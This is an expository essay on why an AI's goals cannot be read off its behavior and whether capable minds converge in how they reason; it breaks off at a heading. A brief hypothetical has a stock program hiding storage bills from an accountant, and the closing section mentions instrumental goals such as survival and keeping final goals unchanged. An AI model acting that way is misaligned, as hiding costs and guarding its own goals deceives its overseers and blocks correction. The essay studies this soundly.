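### Why the simplest explanation may not be the right one

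When many theories fit their data, scientists prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. The theory that an agent wants the opposite of everything it gets sounds absurdly complicated, so Occam's razor ought to rule it out.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior does not separate its goals from its reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They construct what they call degenerate pairs, each made of a planner and a reward function that together produce the agent's policy. In one, the agent wants nothing and its planner has the policy built in. In another, the agent wants only to do what the policy prescribes and always takes the action it wants most. Reversing both parts of that pair gives a third, in which the agent wants only to avoid what the policy prescribes and always takes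 the action it wants least. A programmer can write any of these by adding a line or two to the program for the policy. No pair that produces the policy can be much shorter than that program, because the policy follows from the planner and reward function in one short step. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.

The true pair also has a mirror image. If a shopkeeper wants profit and is fairly good at getting it, we can also describe him as wanting losses and being fairly bad at getting them. The instructions "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are about equally long, so length gives almost no reason to prefer one description over the other.

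These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every rival takes a million characters, but choosing a language because it favors the true pair would require already knowing that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

They also argue, but don't prove, that the pair a sensible person would give is more complicated than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people's goals and biases would have to include how strong this effect is in each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A degenerate pair can omit all of this, because an agent that wants only to follow its policy never makes a mistake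 and so has no biases to describe.

A good objection to this step is that the sensible account can be complicated without anything simpler producing the same behavior. People may really act from wants and beliefs. If so, the shortest program for their behavior could include those wants and beliefs, and the degenerate pairs would have to contain that program too. The same trick is possible in physics, where we could treat the whole history of the universe as its starting condition and say that the laws do nothing, but physicists who prefer simple theories reject that description.

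The objection weakens the claim that simplicity would favor a degenerate pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture. It does little to rule out the mirror image, which is about as short as the true pair even if the true pair is the shortest. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem either, because the agent that wants nothing has a planner that never uses a reward and so can run as fast as the policy does.

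### Beliefs and desires trade off too

So far the planner has included everything about the agent except its goals. Even if we assume the planner is flawless, a similar ambiguity arises between what the agent believes and what it wants.

Suppose the shop's owner bets on tomorrow's weather. Decision theorists standardly describe her as maximizing expected utility. For each outcome, they multiply how probable she thinks it is by how much she values what she would get, and add the results. Two different descriptions of her are:

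- She gives rain a probability of 0.5 and dry weather 0.5, and a dollar is worth 10 to her in either case.
- She gives rain a probability of 0.8 and dry weather 0.2, and a dollar is worth 6.25 to her if it rains and 25 if it is dry.

Suppose a bet pays *x* dollars if it rains and *y* dollars if it is dry. Under the first description, its value to her is 0.5 × 10 × *x* + 0.5 × 10 × *y*, which is 5*x* + 5*y*. Under the second, it is 0.8 × 6.25 × *x* + 0.2 × 25 × *y*, which is also 5*x* + 5*y*, so she ranks every such bet the same way under both. Yet her opinions and tastes are unremarkable under the first description, while under the second she is fairly sure of rain and cares four times as much about a dollar on a dry day as on a rainy one.

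*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives the general method. We can replace the probabilities of any agent who maximizes expected utility with any others, as long as nothing she thought possible gets a probability of zero. If we also multiply the value of her payoffs in each state of the world by the old probability divided by the new one, she will still make the same bets. Here, 10 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 is 6.25, and 10 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2 is 25.

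A proof published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 does not rule this out. It shows that if a person's choices obey certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, but only on the assumption that a payoff's value does not depend on the state of the world, so that a dollar is worth the same in rain as in sunshine. Some of the axioms are meant to express this assumption. They require, for example, that if the owner prefers two dollars to one when it rains, she also prefers two to one when it is dry. She passes that test on both descriptions, because the axioms constrain how she ranks prizes within each kind of weather, but not how much a prize in one is worth compared with the same prize in the other.

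Even what counts as the same prize is partly up to us. Suppose the owner could also be paid in tokens that exchange for one dollar if it rains and two if it is dry. If we assume that a dollar has constant value, her bets imply that she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. If we assume that a token has constant value, the same bets imply probabilities of one third for rain and two thirds for dry weather. We have to assume which prize has constant value, because her choices cannot confirm it.

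One solution is to ask her how likely she thinks rain is, if we trust her answer. Another is to let her influence the weather. We could offer her a prize that she will receive rain or shine, and a way to make a dry day more likely. If a dollar is worth the same to her on wet and dry days, a bigger prize gives her no more reason to interfere. If it is worth four times as much on a dry day, then the bigger the prize, the more she will pay to prevent rain. Baccelli reports that many decision theorists consider this kind of influence the only solution based on choices alone. He argues that there are others, and that some rivals to expected utility theory are less affected by the problem.

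### Risk, delay and rules of thumb

Even with full information about an agent, we would have to decide which of its features to call values and which to call reasoning. One test is to imagine giving the agent a different goal and ask which features would carry over. Those should count as reasoning, and the rest as values.

Suppose a woman takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing. If the second $50 would do her less good than the first, her caution comes from her values. If she suspects the coin is rigged against her, it comes from her beliefs. She might also trust the coin and value every dollar equally, but still give a good outcome less weight than its probability when she decides. She would then probably be just as cautious if the stakes were lives or grains of sand, which would make her caution part of how she reasons. But if she dislikes gambling itself, so that a prize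 won by chance is worth less to her, her caution again comes from her values.

A person's choices can narrow down the explanation a little. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. Someone who maximizes expected utility could not have both preferences, however they value the sums of money. This is the Allais paradox, and it seems to put the cause in people's reasoning. Yet someone could reply that getting nothing is a worse outcome after turning down a certain million, because of the regret, which would put the cause back in their values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about which answers to this puzzle are rational, and that they sometimes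 change their minds when they hear an argument.

The philosophical draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows that attitudes to risk can also hide odd beliefs. Suppose one person is 0.5 confident that a coin will land heads and 0.5 confident that it will land tails, and uses those numbers in her decisions. A second person is about 0.71 confident in each, which adds up to more than one, but she squares her confidence before acting on it. Since 0.71 squared is about 0.5, they bet alike. If every confidence level the second person has is the square root of the first person's, and she squares them all, nobody can tell the two apart by their choices between bets.

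Delayed rewards raise the same difficulty. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, an agent has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent must wait. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full value. An agent that cares as much about the future as the present, but believes there is a 10 percent chance at each step that everything will end, makes the same calculation, so an observer could mistake its belief for impatience. An agent's impatience is a value if it would still prefer the earlier reward when it was certain of surviving and had all the time it needed to think. If it neglects the future because it cannot plan more than a few steps ahead, whatever its goal, the neglect comes from its reasoning.

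Some people would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, but on day 30 they take the $100. Armstrong and Mindermann list such inconsistency over time among the ways people depart from rationality. It could also reflect a value, if the person always cares most about the present moment. If someone puts the money in a locked account to stop herself from taking it early, we have some reason to call the later choice a lapse, though this favors her earlier preference over her later one.

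A rule of thumb can begin as part of an AI's reasoning and become one of its goals. Suppose the stock program learned during a rainy year never to let umbrellas run low, because running out cost the shop money. The climate has since changed, but the program still follows the rule. If it drops the rule when shown that umbrellas now lose money, the rule was part of its reasoning about profit. If it accepts the figures but rents more storage for umbrellas and hides the bills from the accountant, it has evidently come to want the umbrellas for their own sake.

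But the program might do neither and keep ordering out of habit, without ever planning to protect its supply. There may be no exact moment when such a habit becomes a goal. Two of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs describe this program equally well, one as wanting to follow the rule and the other as wanting nothing but following it anyway.

### What it helps to assume that an agent is rational

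Philosophers had met this problem in the study of language, as in Davidson's case of the friend who admires a "yawl". According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson held that nobody can correctly attribute beliefs without regard to norms of coherence and rationality. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. Under his rules, we credit it with the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs. We then expect it to do what is rational given those beliefs and desires.

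This rules out the anti-rational planner, and it works well in practice when the assumption is roughly true. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. Using those preferences improved the service's recommendations by 16 to 24 percent on a measure of route quality.

Some ambiguity remains even for a perfectly rational agent. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem for the case where the agent behaves optimally and the observer knows its discount factor and how its actions affect the world. Behavior then determines the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", a set of bonuses and penalties that cancel out. For example, leaving discounting aside, suppose a walker gains a point for every meter she climbs and loses one for every meter she descends. Every route from the station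 to her hotel earns the same total, so the points don't change her best route, and nobody could tell from it whether she cares about them.

A greater danger is that the method produces an answer even when its assumption is false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) discusses a version that assumes agents mostly choose what they value most but sometimes choose other things. Under this assumption, any policy that gives every action some chance can be explained as reward-seeking, though the implied reward need not be the agent's own. Suppose the stock program wants profit but has a bizarre theory of the weather. An interpreter who assumes it reasons well will confidently conclude that it values stocking umbrellas, while one who assumes it wants profit will conclude that it reasons badly. Neither has discovered which is true, because each assumed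 from the start that either the reasoning or the goal was normal.

Interpreters can also allow for human error. Under Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, as described on Lander University's philosophy pages, we attribute to others the attitudes we suppose we would have in their circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational that observation alone cannot supply. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where they are being foolish. The practice has a good record among humans, who as members of one species can reasonably use themselves as a guide to one another. But an AI has no biological needs for Dennett's rule about desires to start from, and the principle of humanity takes for granted that the AI resembles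 us.

### More varied tests

Watching an agent in new surroundings does remove some ambiguities. If the same steps led the walker to different places, the points for climbing would no longer cancel, and we might learn from her route whether she wanted them. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that observing an agent in a wide enough range of environments can settle this kind of question if the agent always acts optimally. Without that assumption, their result that behavior alone cannot separate goals from reasoning still holds, because the policy in their proof already specifies what the agent does in every situation.

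Testing the stock program would still be useful. The owner could make umbrellas unprofitable, or give the program a perfect weather forecast, and see whether it stops ordering them. If it did, most people would reasonably conclude that it had wanted profit. That conclusion assumes that the program reasons in much the same way in every test, since a planner with a separate quirk for each test would fit any result. This assumption is far weaker than full rationality, and it may be enough for most practical purposes.

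An agent's beliefs about cause and effect are also hard to infer from its behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far an observer can recover an agent's model of the world from what it does. Behavior only partly determines that model, so some uncertainty remains about how the agent will act when conditions change.

### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann end with a poker example. Alice has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is very unlikely, though he has been playing with great confidence. Alice has to call his bet or fold, and she calls.

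Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and think, judging by his manner, that he will probably win. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call, so we can't tell from that single action which one she has. If Alice were a program, we could tell by reading a few lines of her code. One version works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other works it out from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half.

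The code helps only if we read it correctly. A quantity labeled "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and a trained network has no labels. Experiments can show what some parts of a network represent, as the work on addition did for numbers in language models. Similar work on goals would have to find something in the network that represents an outcome, and show that the system acts to bring that outcome about rather than only predicting or describing it.

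### Is there a fact to find?

If no behavior could ever distinguish two accounts of an agent, perhaps they are the same account in different words. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls people who think this constructivists. They think probabilities and utilities are summaries of preferences, so two summaries of the same preferences cannot disagree. Realists, by contrast, think that degrees of confidence exist in the mind and help cause preferences.

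The draft defends a realism that allows some differences to be only differences of notation. Measuring confidence from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1 changes nothing, just as measuring a table in inches instead of meters doesn't change its length. But someone who squares her confidence and someone who does not differ psychologically, and so do the two shop owners who bet alike on the rain. On this view, confidence and desire are separate factors because any admissible state of one could occur with any admissible state of the other.

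A car's navigation system stores a destination, which is its goal, separately from its procedure for finding routes, which is its reasoning. A driver can enter a new destination without changing the procedure, and an engineer can update the procedure without changing the destination. A bug in the procedure and an odd destination could both put the car in the same field, but the first is a fault in reasoning and the second is an odd goal. The distinction is real in such a system because the goal and the reasoning are separate parts of the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows only that a record of the car's movements would not reveal it.

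A thermostat has no such division between goals and reasoning. It switches the heating on when the room is cold, and saying that it wants warmth describes the same mechanism as saying that it follows a rule. A trained network could resemble the navigation system in some of its activities and the thermostat in others. If it has a goal that could be exchanged without changing how it plans, there is a fact about whether its goals or its reasoning are strange. Otherwise, people can divide its behavior between goals and reasoning in whatever way is most useful, and two careful observers could divide it differently without either being wrong.

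## Whether capable reasoners converge on how to form beliefs

If people knew in advance how any capable mind must reason, they could attribute any odd behavior in an AI to its values. In item 21, Yudkowsky expects capable minds to arrive at the same few ways of learning, which gives some hope that people could know this.

Arguments that capable reasoners will converge on how to form beliefs come from computer science, probability theory and evolutionary biology, but they do not all support the same kind of agreement. Two reasoners might make the same predictions using different concepts, or share concepts but use different procedures.

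### Minsky's argument from scarce resources

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people and extraterrestrials could converse because both would think in similar ways, whatever their origins.

Minsky starts from the premise that every problem solver has limited space, time and materials. To cope with those limits, an animal must represent its situation and have processes that work on the representations. He believes that dividing a situation into objects, causes and goals is the most economical way to do this, and that evolution could not easily reach any alternative. He concludes that aliens will use these notions too.

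His case for objects is the most detailed. A scene with fifty features has about a quadrillion subsets of them. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would recognize a new one only if it was almost identical to an old one, so it could hardly ever use what it had learned. Grouping features into objects solves this problem, because a fox that has learned how rabbits run in snow can then apply the lesson to a rabbit in long grass.

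This is a good argument that a learner needs reusable parts, but it does not establish which parts. An animal that lived by smell alone might treat a scent trail as one lasting thing and the rabbit as the trail's freshest end, and its memory could serve it as well as the fox's does.

Minsky also argues that some ideas have no close rivals. According to his sparseness principle, when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the two will tend to be identical. This is because a short set of rules can have a vast range of consequences, but there are very few short sets of rules, so most such ranges do not follow from any of them. Producing slightly different consequences will therefore usually require a much longer set of rules.

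Minsky's main example is arithmetic. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would equal 0, and 4 plus 5 would equal 3. Minsky says such systems are useless for keeping track of real things. That slightly overstates the case, because we count hours and days of the week in much this way, but a shepherd who counted sheep like that would not notice if six went missing.

Minsky also ran an experiment with Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols according to a finite list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to list all such machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules, and looked at the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one, over and over, which Minsky regards as a form of counting. He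 infers that a machine that did something similar but not identical would be far more complicated, so a brain would be unlikely to find it before it had found ordinary counting many times.

Minsky's experiment is suggestive, but it covered only a few thousand machines, all written in one style of rules. Another style could change which machines come first in the list. The people who decided which machines were interesting also already knew how to count, which may have influenced their choice. And minds that share arithmetic may do it in different ways. Some language models add by a process like turning dials, while a child with a pencil works out the same sums by another method.

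Minsky suspects that the ideas of objects, causes and goals are isolated in the same way, but he reports no such search for them. He calls his arguments "very weak". He warns that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple, because standing on two feet feels easy but depends on very complex machinery in the brain. He expects sparseness to fail at some point, since complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways. He also says communication depends on the aliens' willingness to cooperate.

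His most important caveat is that the arguments may apply only to relatively early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival, communication and control over the physical world. He thinks communication may not be feasible beyond those stages. This matters for AI because the systems that worry people most could be well past them.

### One world, many sciences

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher took a nearly opposite view in "Extraterrestrial Science", a chapter in the same volume as Minsky's. He sets out the case at length in *Human Science as Characteristically Human* (2003). He disputes what he calls the one-world, one-science argument. The argument is that common problems lead to common solutions, and intelligent aliens share with us the problem of coping with the same universe, so natural science, which is our solution, is probably theirs too.

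Rescher denies that the aliens share our problem. They would have different bodies, surroundings and needs, so they would want to know different things. A society of porpoises might have no crystallography but a very sophisticated theory of how water moves, and mole-like creatures might never think of studying optics. Beings on a planet without lodestones or electrical storms might never have reason to theorize about electromagnetism. He points out that human astronomy owes a good deal to our having eyes, living on the surface of a planet and growing food by the seasons.

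Alien science could differ from ours in more than its choice of subject. Rescher imagines an arithmetic that compares quantities without using numbers. He also imagines sciences that don't address the same things, as was true in key respects of Galen's medicine, which explained disease by bodily fluids called humors, and Pasteur's, which explained it by bacteria. He thinks aliens might just manage to teach us a science of that kind but almost certainly could not explain it to us. Although he guesses that intelligent life has evolved on about 10¹⁴ planets, he suspects that human science may be unique. He calls his calculations suggestive rather than conclusive.

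Yet Rescher accepts that inquirers who ask exactly the same question about nature will get the same answer. He and Minsky therefore disagree mostly about which questions other minds would ask and in what terms. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), he allows that natural science can support valid claims about reality, but holds that the reality it describes is characteristically human.

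Rescher's examples are most convincing for young sciences. People cannot hear ultrasound or see radio waves, but physicists study both with instruments. One subject also tends to lead to another. Porpoises who wanted to explain why warm water rises would need a theory of heat, and they would need to know something about materials to measure heat well. Rescher could reply that porpoises need not wonder about warm water at all. But a civilization that could build spacecraft or computers would have had to ask many of the questions that human engineers ask.

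The philosopher Norman Swartz is even more doubtful that other minds would repeat our discoveries. His *Beyond Experience* (2001) quotes the computer scientist Michael Arbib, who thought that any technological civilization must have numbers and would recognize Newton's laws as a reasonable first approximation. Swartz answers that people had worked on the same problems since ancient times but nobody before Newton had conceived of the world as Newton did, and that aliens might calculate a projectile's path without our concepts of mass, length and time.

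Octopuses and mammals evolved similar eyes separately, and some writers had treated such cases as a sign that evolution would also lead to similar theories of physics. Swartz replies that such convergence is rare, and that the step from similar anatomy to similar thought depends on an analogy. Some biologists, notably Simon Conway Morris, think that convergence is common, but even if they are right, similar eyes are weak evidence that species would arrive at similar theories of gravity.

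Swartz's best example comes from the 1920s, when Erwin Schrödinger and Werner Heisenberg produced different versions of quantum mechanics. Schrödinger's used the mathematics of waves, and Heisenberg's used matrices, which are tables of numbers. Swartz suggests that if two civilizations each had only one of these kinds of mathematics, neither would understand the other's physics or even realize that a message from the other contained mathematics. But the example also supports a limited kind of convergence. Although the two theories' concepts looked quite different, physicists soon established that they make the same predictions, so the same experiments confirmed both.

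### How shared evidence produces agreement

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the predictions of two agents with different priors converge if the agents meet a certain condition, watch the same endless stream of observations and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Suppose several agents watch someone flip a coin, and none of them has been told how often it lands heads in the long run. Statisticians often represent uncertainty of this kind with a Beta prior, written Beta(*a*, *b*). An agent with this prior estimates the probability that the next flip will be heads as follows:

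estimate = (*a* + heads so far) ÷ (*a* + *b* + flips so far)

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect on the estimate as having already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. An agent with Beta(1, 1) initially treats every long-run rate of heads as equally likely. An agent with Beta(1, 19) initially expects about one head in twenty. A third agent is certain the coin is fair. Suppose 70 percent of the flips are heads.

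| Heads and flips so far | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 19) | Certain that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 in 10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

After ten flips, the first two agents are still far apart. After a thousand they nearly agree, because their priors carry only as much weight as 2 and 20 flips. The third agent never changes its mind, because it gave every rival hypothesis a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. But an agent that started at a million to one in favor of a fair coin, with its doubt spread evenly over the other rates, would consider a fair coin and a biased one about equally likely after 140 heads in 200 flips.

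Blackwell and Dubins's condition excludes the agent who cannot learn. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an open lecture for economists, states it in terms of *P* and *Q*, the probabilities that two agents give to everything that could happen in the whole endless sequence. The condition is that *Q* gives zero probability to every event to which *P* gives zero. Mathematicians call this absolute continuity. If it holds, then with probability 1 according to *Q*,

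the largest gap between *P*(*A* given the evidence so far) and *Q*(*A* given the evidence so far) → 0

where *A* can be any event in the future, however remote. If the condition also holds with *P* and *Q* exchanged, both agents expect the gap to vanish. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, put the two-way condition in plain words as agreement on which events are possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums it up as a requirement that the agents be "not too opinionated".

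The condition is stricter than these descriptions suggest. Suppose the coin is fair. The third agent gives probability 1 to a long-run rate of exactly one half. The first agent spreads its probability over a continuous range of rates, so it gives each single rate, including one half, a probability of zero. The two will disagree forever about whether the rate is exactly one half, even though the first agent's estimate for the next flip approaches 0.50. *Compatible Measures and Merging* identifies many cases like this, where forecasts of the near future converge even though the condition fails. Agreement about the near future is enough for most practical purposes.

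Convergence can also take a very long time. After 1,000 flips with 700 heads, the first agent thinks there is about a 50% chance that the coin's long-run rate of heads is above 0.70, while the second thinks the chance is about 20%. On harder questions, two agents could satisfy the condition and still disagree for as long as they both exist. Even a reasoner that favors grue will come to expect green emeralds if "all emeralds are green" is true and it gives that hypothesis a probability above zero, but the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes.

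Agents who follow Bayes' rule perfectly can even disagree more at first after seeing the same evidence. If a weather station reports rain, an agent that trusts the station becomes more confident of rain, while an agent that thinks someone has rigged it to report the opposite becomes less confident.

The theorem also assumes that both agents receive the same observations. Rescher's porpoises and moles would not, even on the same planet, because they would notice different things. The phrase "with probability 1 according to *Q*" describes what an agent expects, so if something happens that both agents had ruled out, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

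Still, a reasoner that refuses to converge can lose money. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a related result about betting. If two forecasters' predictions don't come together, a gambler can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against his forecasts. For example, the agent who is certain that the coin is fair should accept bets at even odds. If a gambler stakes 40 percent of her money on heads each time, she multiplies her money by 1.4 when the coin lands heads and by 0.6 when it lands tails. After 700 heads and 300 tails, she will have more than 10³⁵ times what she started with. Bayes' rule doesn't require the agent to change its mind, but few people would call it a capable forecaster.

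### A prior for every computable world

A reasoner that ruled out almost nothing could learn in almost any world. Ray Solomonoff described such a reasoner in 1964. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The reasoner predicts by adding up the weights of the programs that fit what it has seen.

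Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that this method gives to data beginning with the sequence *x*. Let μ be the process that really produces the data, and assume that a computer could calculate its probabilities. Let *K*(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Leaving aside a constant factor that depends on technical choices, Solomonoff's method satisfies a dominance inequality:

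*M*(*x*) ≥ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × μ(*x*)

The method gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The fraction may be tiny, but it doesn't shrink as data accumulate. This requirement is stronger than Blackwell and Dubins's condition, since a method that satisfies it never gives zero probability to something the true process allows.

The inequality also limits the reasoner's errors. We can measure the cost of using *M* instead of the truth by how much less probability it gives to what happens, counting each halving as one bit. The inequality means that the total cost can never exceed *K*(μ) bits. Every prediction that differs from the true probability adds to the expected cost, by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the square of the difference. For data made up of zeros and ones, this leads to Solomonoff's error bound:

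expected total of (predicted probability of a 1 − true probability of a 1)² ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) × *K*(μ) ≈ 0.35 × *K*(μ)

The total includes every prediction the reasoner will ever make. If the shortest program for the true process is 100 bits long, the total is at most about 35. Each prediction that is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01, so the reasoner can expect to make no more than about 3,500 such predictions, however long it goes on. In any world that a computer can simulate, two reasoners of this kind would both approach the true probabilities, so their predictions would converge even if they began with very different expectations.

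But the length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, someone can write a translator from one to the other. If the translator is *c* bits long, the shortest program for a process in one language is at most *c* bits longer than in the other. Mathematicians often ignore this constant, because it stays the same while the data grow without limit.

A finite mind can't ignore the constant *c*. If *c* is 10,000 bits, the error bound can rise by about 3,500, which allows roughly 350,000 more predictions that are wrong by at least 0.1. The reasoner may not make that many errors, but the theorem no longer rules them out. The constant can also be as large as we like, because someone could contrive a language in which the shortest program that fits the record so far predicts something absurd next. Armstrong and Mindermann had to exclude languages like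 this. Minsky's result about counting depends on a similar choice.

No one can build Solomonoff's reasoner either, because no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will produce more output. A real reasoner therefore has to use shortcuts. Different shortcuts may lead to different predictions, and the bound doesn't apply to every shortcut. The bound also assumes that the reasoner survives its mistakes, but an animal learning which mushrooms are poisonous would not survive 3,500 mistakes.

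### Why no way of learning is best in every world

Solomonoff's method favors simple patterns. According to one of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, any two learners do equally well on cases they have not seen when their performance is averaged over every possible rule that assigns an answer to each case, with all rules counted equally. These theorems may seem to show that a preference for simple patterns has no advantage over any other.

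For example, suppose it has rained on each of the last ten days, and two forecasters predict the next three. One predicts three wet days and the other predicts three dry days. There are eight possible sequences of wet and dry days. Whenever the first forecaster gets two days right in one sequence, the second gets two right in the sequence with wet and dry days swapped. If every sequence counts equally, both average one and a half correct predictions out of three, so the ten days of rain don't favor either forecast.

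The theorems show that no method of learning is best in every possible world, so logic alone does not require capable minds to learn in the same way. Any argument that they will converge must assume something about the world they are in.

The usual reply is that our world is not random. Treating every sequence of wet and dry days as equally likely is the same as assuming that a separate flip of a fair coin decides each day's weather. The agent who saw 700 heads in 1,000 flips and learned nothing makes the same assumption. In such a world the past contains no information about the future, so every learner does equally well.

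Worlds as regular as ours are very rare among the mathematical possibilities. Fewer than one in a million sequences of zeros and ones of any given length have a description more than 20 digits shorter than themselves, because, as Minsky pointed out, there are too few short descriptions. Yet astronomers can calculate centuries of eclipses from a few laws and measurements, and computers store ordinary photographs in a small fraction of the space that random dots would need. A learner that expects patterns therefore has an advantage in our world.

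This reply shows that our world has patterns, but not which prior suits them best, and many different priors could exploit the same patterns. Our evidence that the world is orderly also comes from the past, so using it to defend predictions about the future already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. The philosopher David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century. It matters less for people who only want to forecast what AI systems will be like. If the world stays orderly, the systems that keep predicting well will be those that exploit its order, and if it doesn't, forecasts about AI will fail along with all the others.

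### Selection for accurate beliefs

Evolution may explain how animals came to expect the right patterns. In 1969, the philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". His argument requires that offspring inherit ways of generalizing from experience, that these affect what an animal does, and that mistakes reduce its chances of having descendants. Wherever all three are true, animals with separate origins should evolve expectations that work.

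An animal can act well on inaccurate beliefs. Suppose it hears a rustle in the grass. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying beside a snake does as much harm as losing 100. The animal does best to run whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 100, even though nearly all its alarms may then be false. It might run because it correctly thinks that a snake is unlikely but too dangerous to risk, or because it wrongly believes that every rustle is a snake. Natural selection would not favor the accurate belief over the false one if both made the animal run on the same occasions and needed brains that use the same amount of energy.

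Rescher makes a similar point about human science. Evolution requires minds to fit nature only well enough for their purposes, so a theory can succeed in practice despite errors too small, or in the wrong place, to cause failure. Selection also acts only in the conditions a creature's ancestors met. Human intuitions about motion work well for thrown stones but fail badly near the speed of light. Physicists corrected those intuitions by experiment, so an inherited expectation need not be permanent.

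In *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that what counts as a reason for belief ultimately depends on the attitudes of thinkers. Many philosophers hold instead that evidence gives every thinker the same reasons for belief, whatever their attitudes, and people might also draw that conclusion from Quine's remark. Natural selection helped shape our judgments about these reasons, and Street asks why those judgments should match standards that are independent of us. If selection had nothing to do with the standards, a match would be a remarkable coincidence. Someone could answer that selection led us to detect the standards. Street thinks there is a better explanation that doesn't mention them, which is that our ancestors left more descendants when they treated certain things as evidence for others.

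A critic could answer that treating dark clouds as evidence of rain was useful because dark clouds tend to come before rain, whatever anyone's attitude to them. Street can accept this and still ask why it gives a reason to a creature that does not care about getting such things right. The critic can also ask what standards of evidence Street used to learn about evolution.

This dispute matters less for predicting what minds will do than for judging whether they are mistaken. Even if Street is right, animals that evolved in similar conditions should still come to treat clouds as a sign of rain. But we could no longer be sure that a capable mind with different standards of evidence was mistaken by any standards except our own.

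Training a language model resembles natural selection in one respect, because it adjusts the network to predict more accurately. It therefore favors whatever works on the training examples, as it did in the image networks that relied on texture. Its limits are much like those Rescher describes. Selection may shape what a mind wants as well as what it expects, but Quine's argument is only about expectations.

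### What independent minds would share

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick suggests that people might find objective knowledge by looking for what many independently evolved minds have in common. If the arguments for convergence are roughly right, that search should start with predictions about things all those minds have observed.

Suppose two AI systems with different origins forecast rain for the same city every day for ten years, and both see the same measurements and learn from the results. Their forecasts should come to agree closely, since each system has had thousands of chances to correct its errors. They might not if one has a prior that rules out the truth or a method too crude to find it. But it is reasonable to expect close agreement between systems that people would call good at forecasting.

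The two systems might still disagree sharply about the probability of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, because ten years of data provide little evidence about it and their priors would matter a great deal. They might also describe the weather with different concepts, as the two versions of quantum mechanics describe atoms. Only research on the systems themselves, such as measurements of how similar separately trained networks become, can show how often systems differ in this way. One system might calculate its forecast from the laws of physics and the other by comparing the day with similar days in the past. One of them might also know nothing about snow if nobody had ever asked it about snow.

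People trying to infer an AI's goals can therefore rely on convergence most where the AI has had plenty of feedback. If a system that forecasts rain very well plans an outdoor wedding for a day that is almost certain to be wet, it probably expected the rain. If the same system does something strange the first time it controls a power station, the cause could be strange expectations about power stations, strange goals, or both.

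## Whether capable agents converge on how to plan and choose

A system that forecasts rain needs only accurate beliefs, but one that runs a power station also has to decide what to do. Writers on AI often merge two claims about how capable agents will decide. The first is that these agents will share methods, such as splitting a problem into parts, looking ahead and using resources to get useful information. The second is that they will share instrumental goals, such as surviving, gaining resources and keeping their final goals unchanged.

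Sharing methods of reasoning doesn't imply sharing instrumental goals, or the reverse. A monk and a banker may both plan their week in advance, though only the banker is trying to get rich. A hedgehog that rolls into a ball and a general who fortifies a town are both protecting themselves, but only the general has planned it. Shared methods would make an AI's reasoning less alien, while shared instrumental goals would help us predict what it will do even if its final goals were alien.

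### Why planners divide problems

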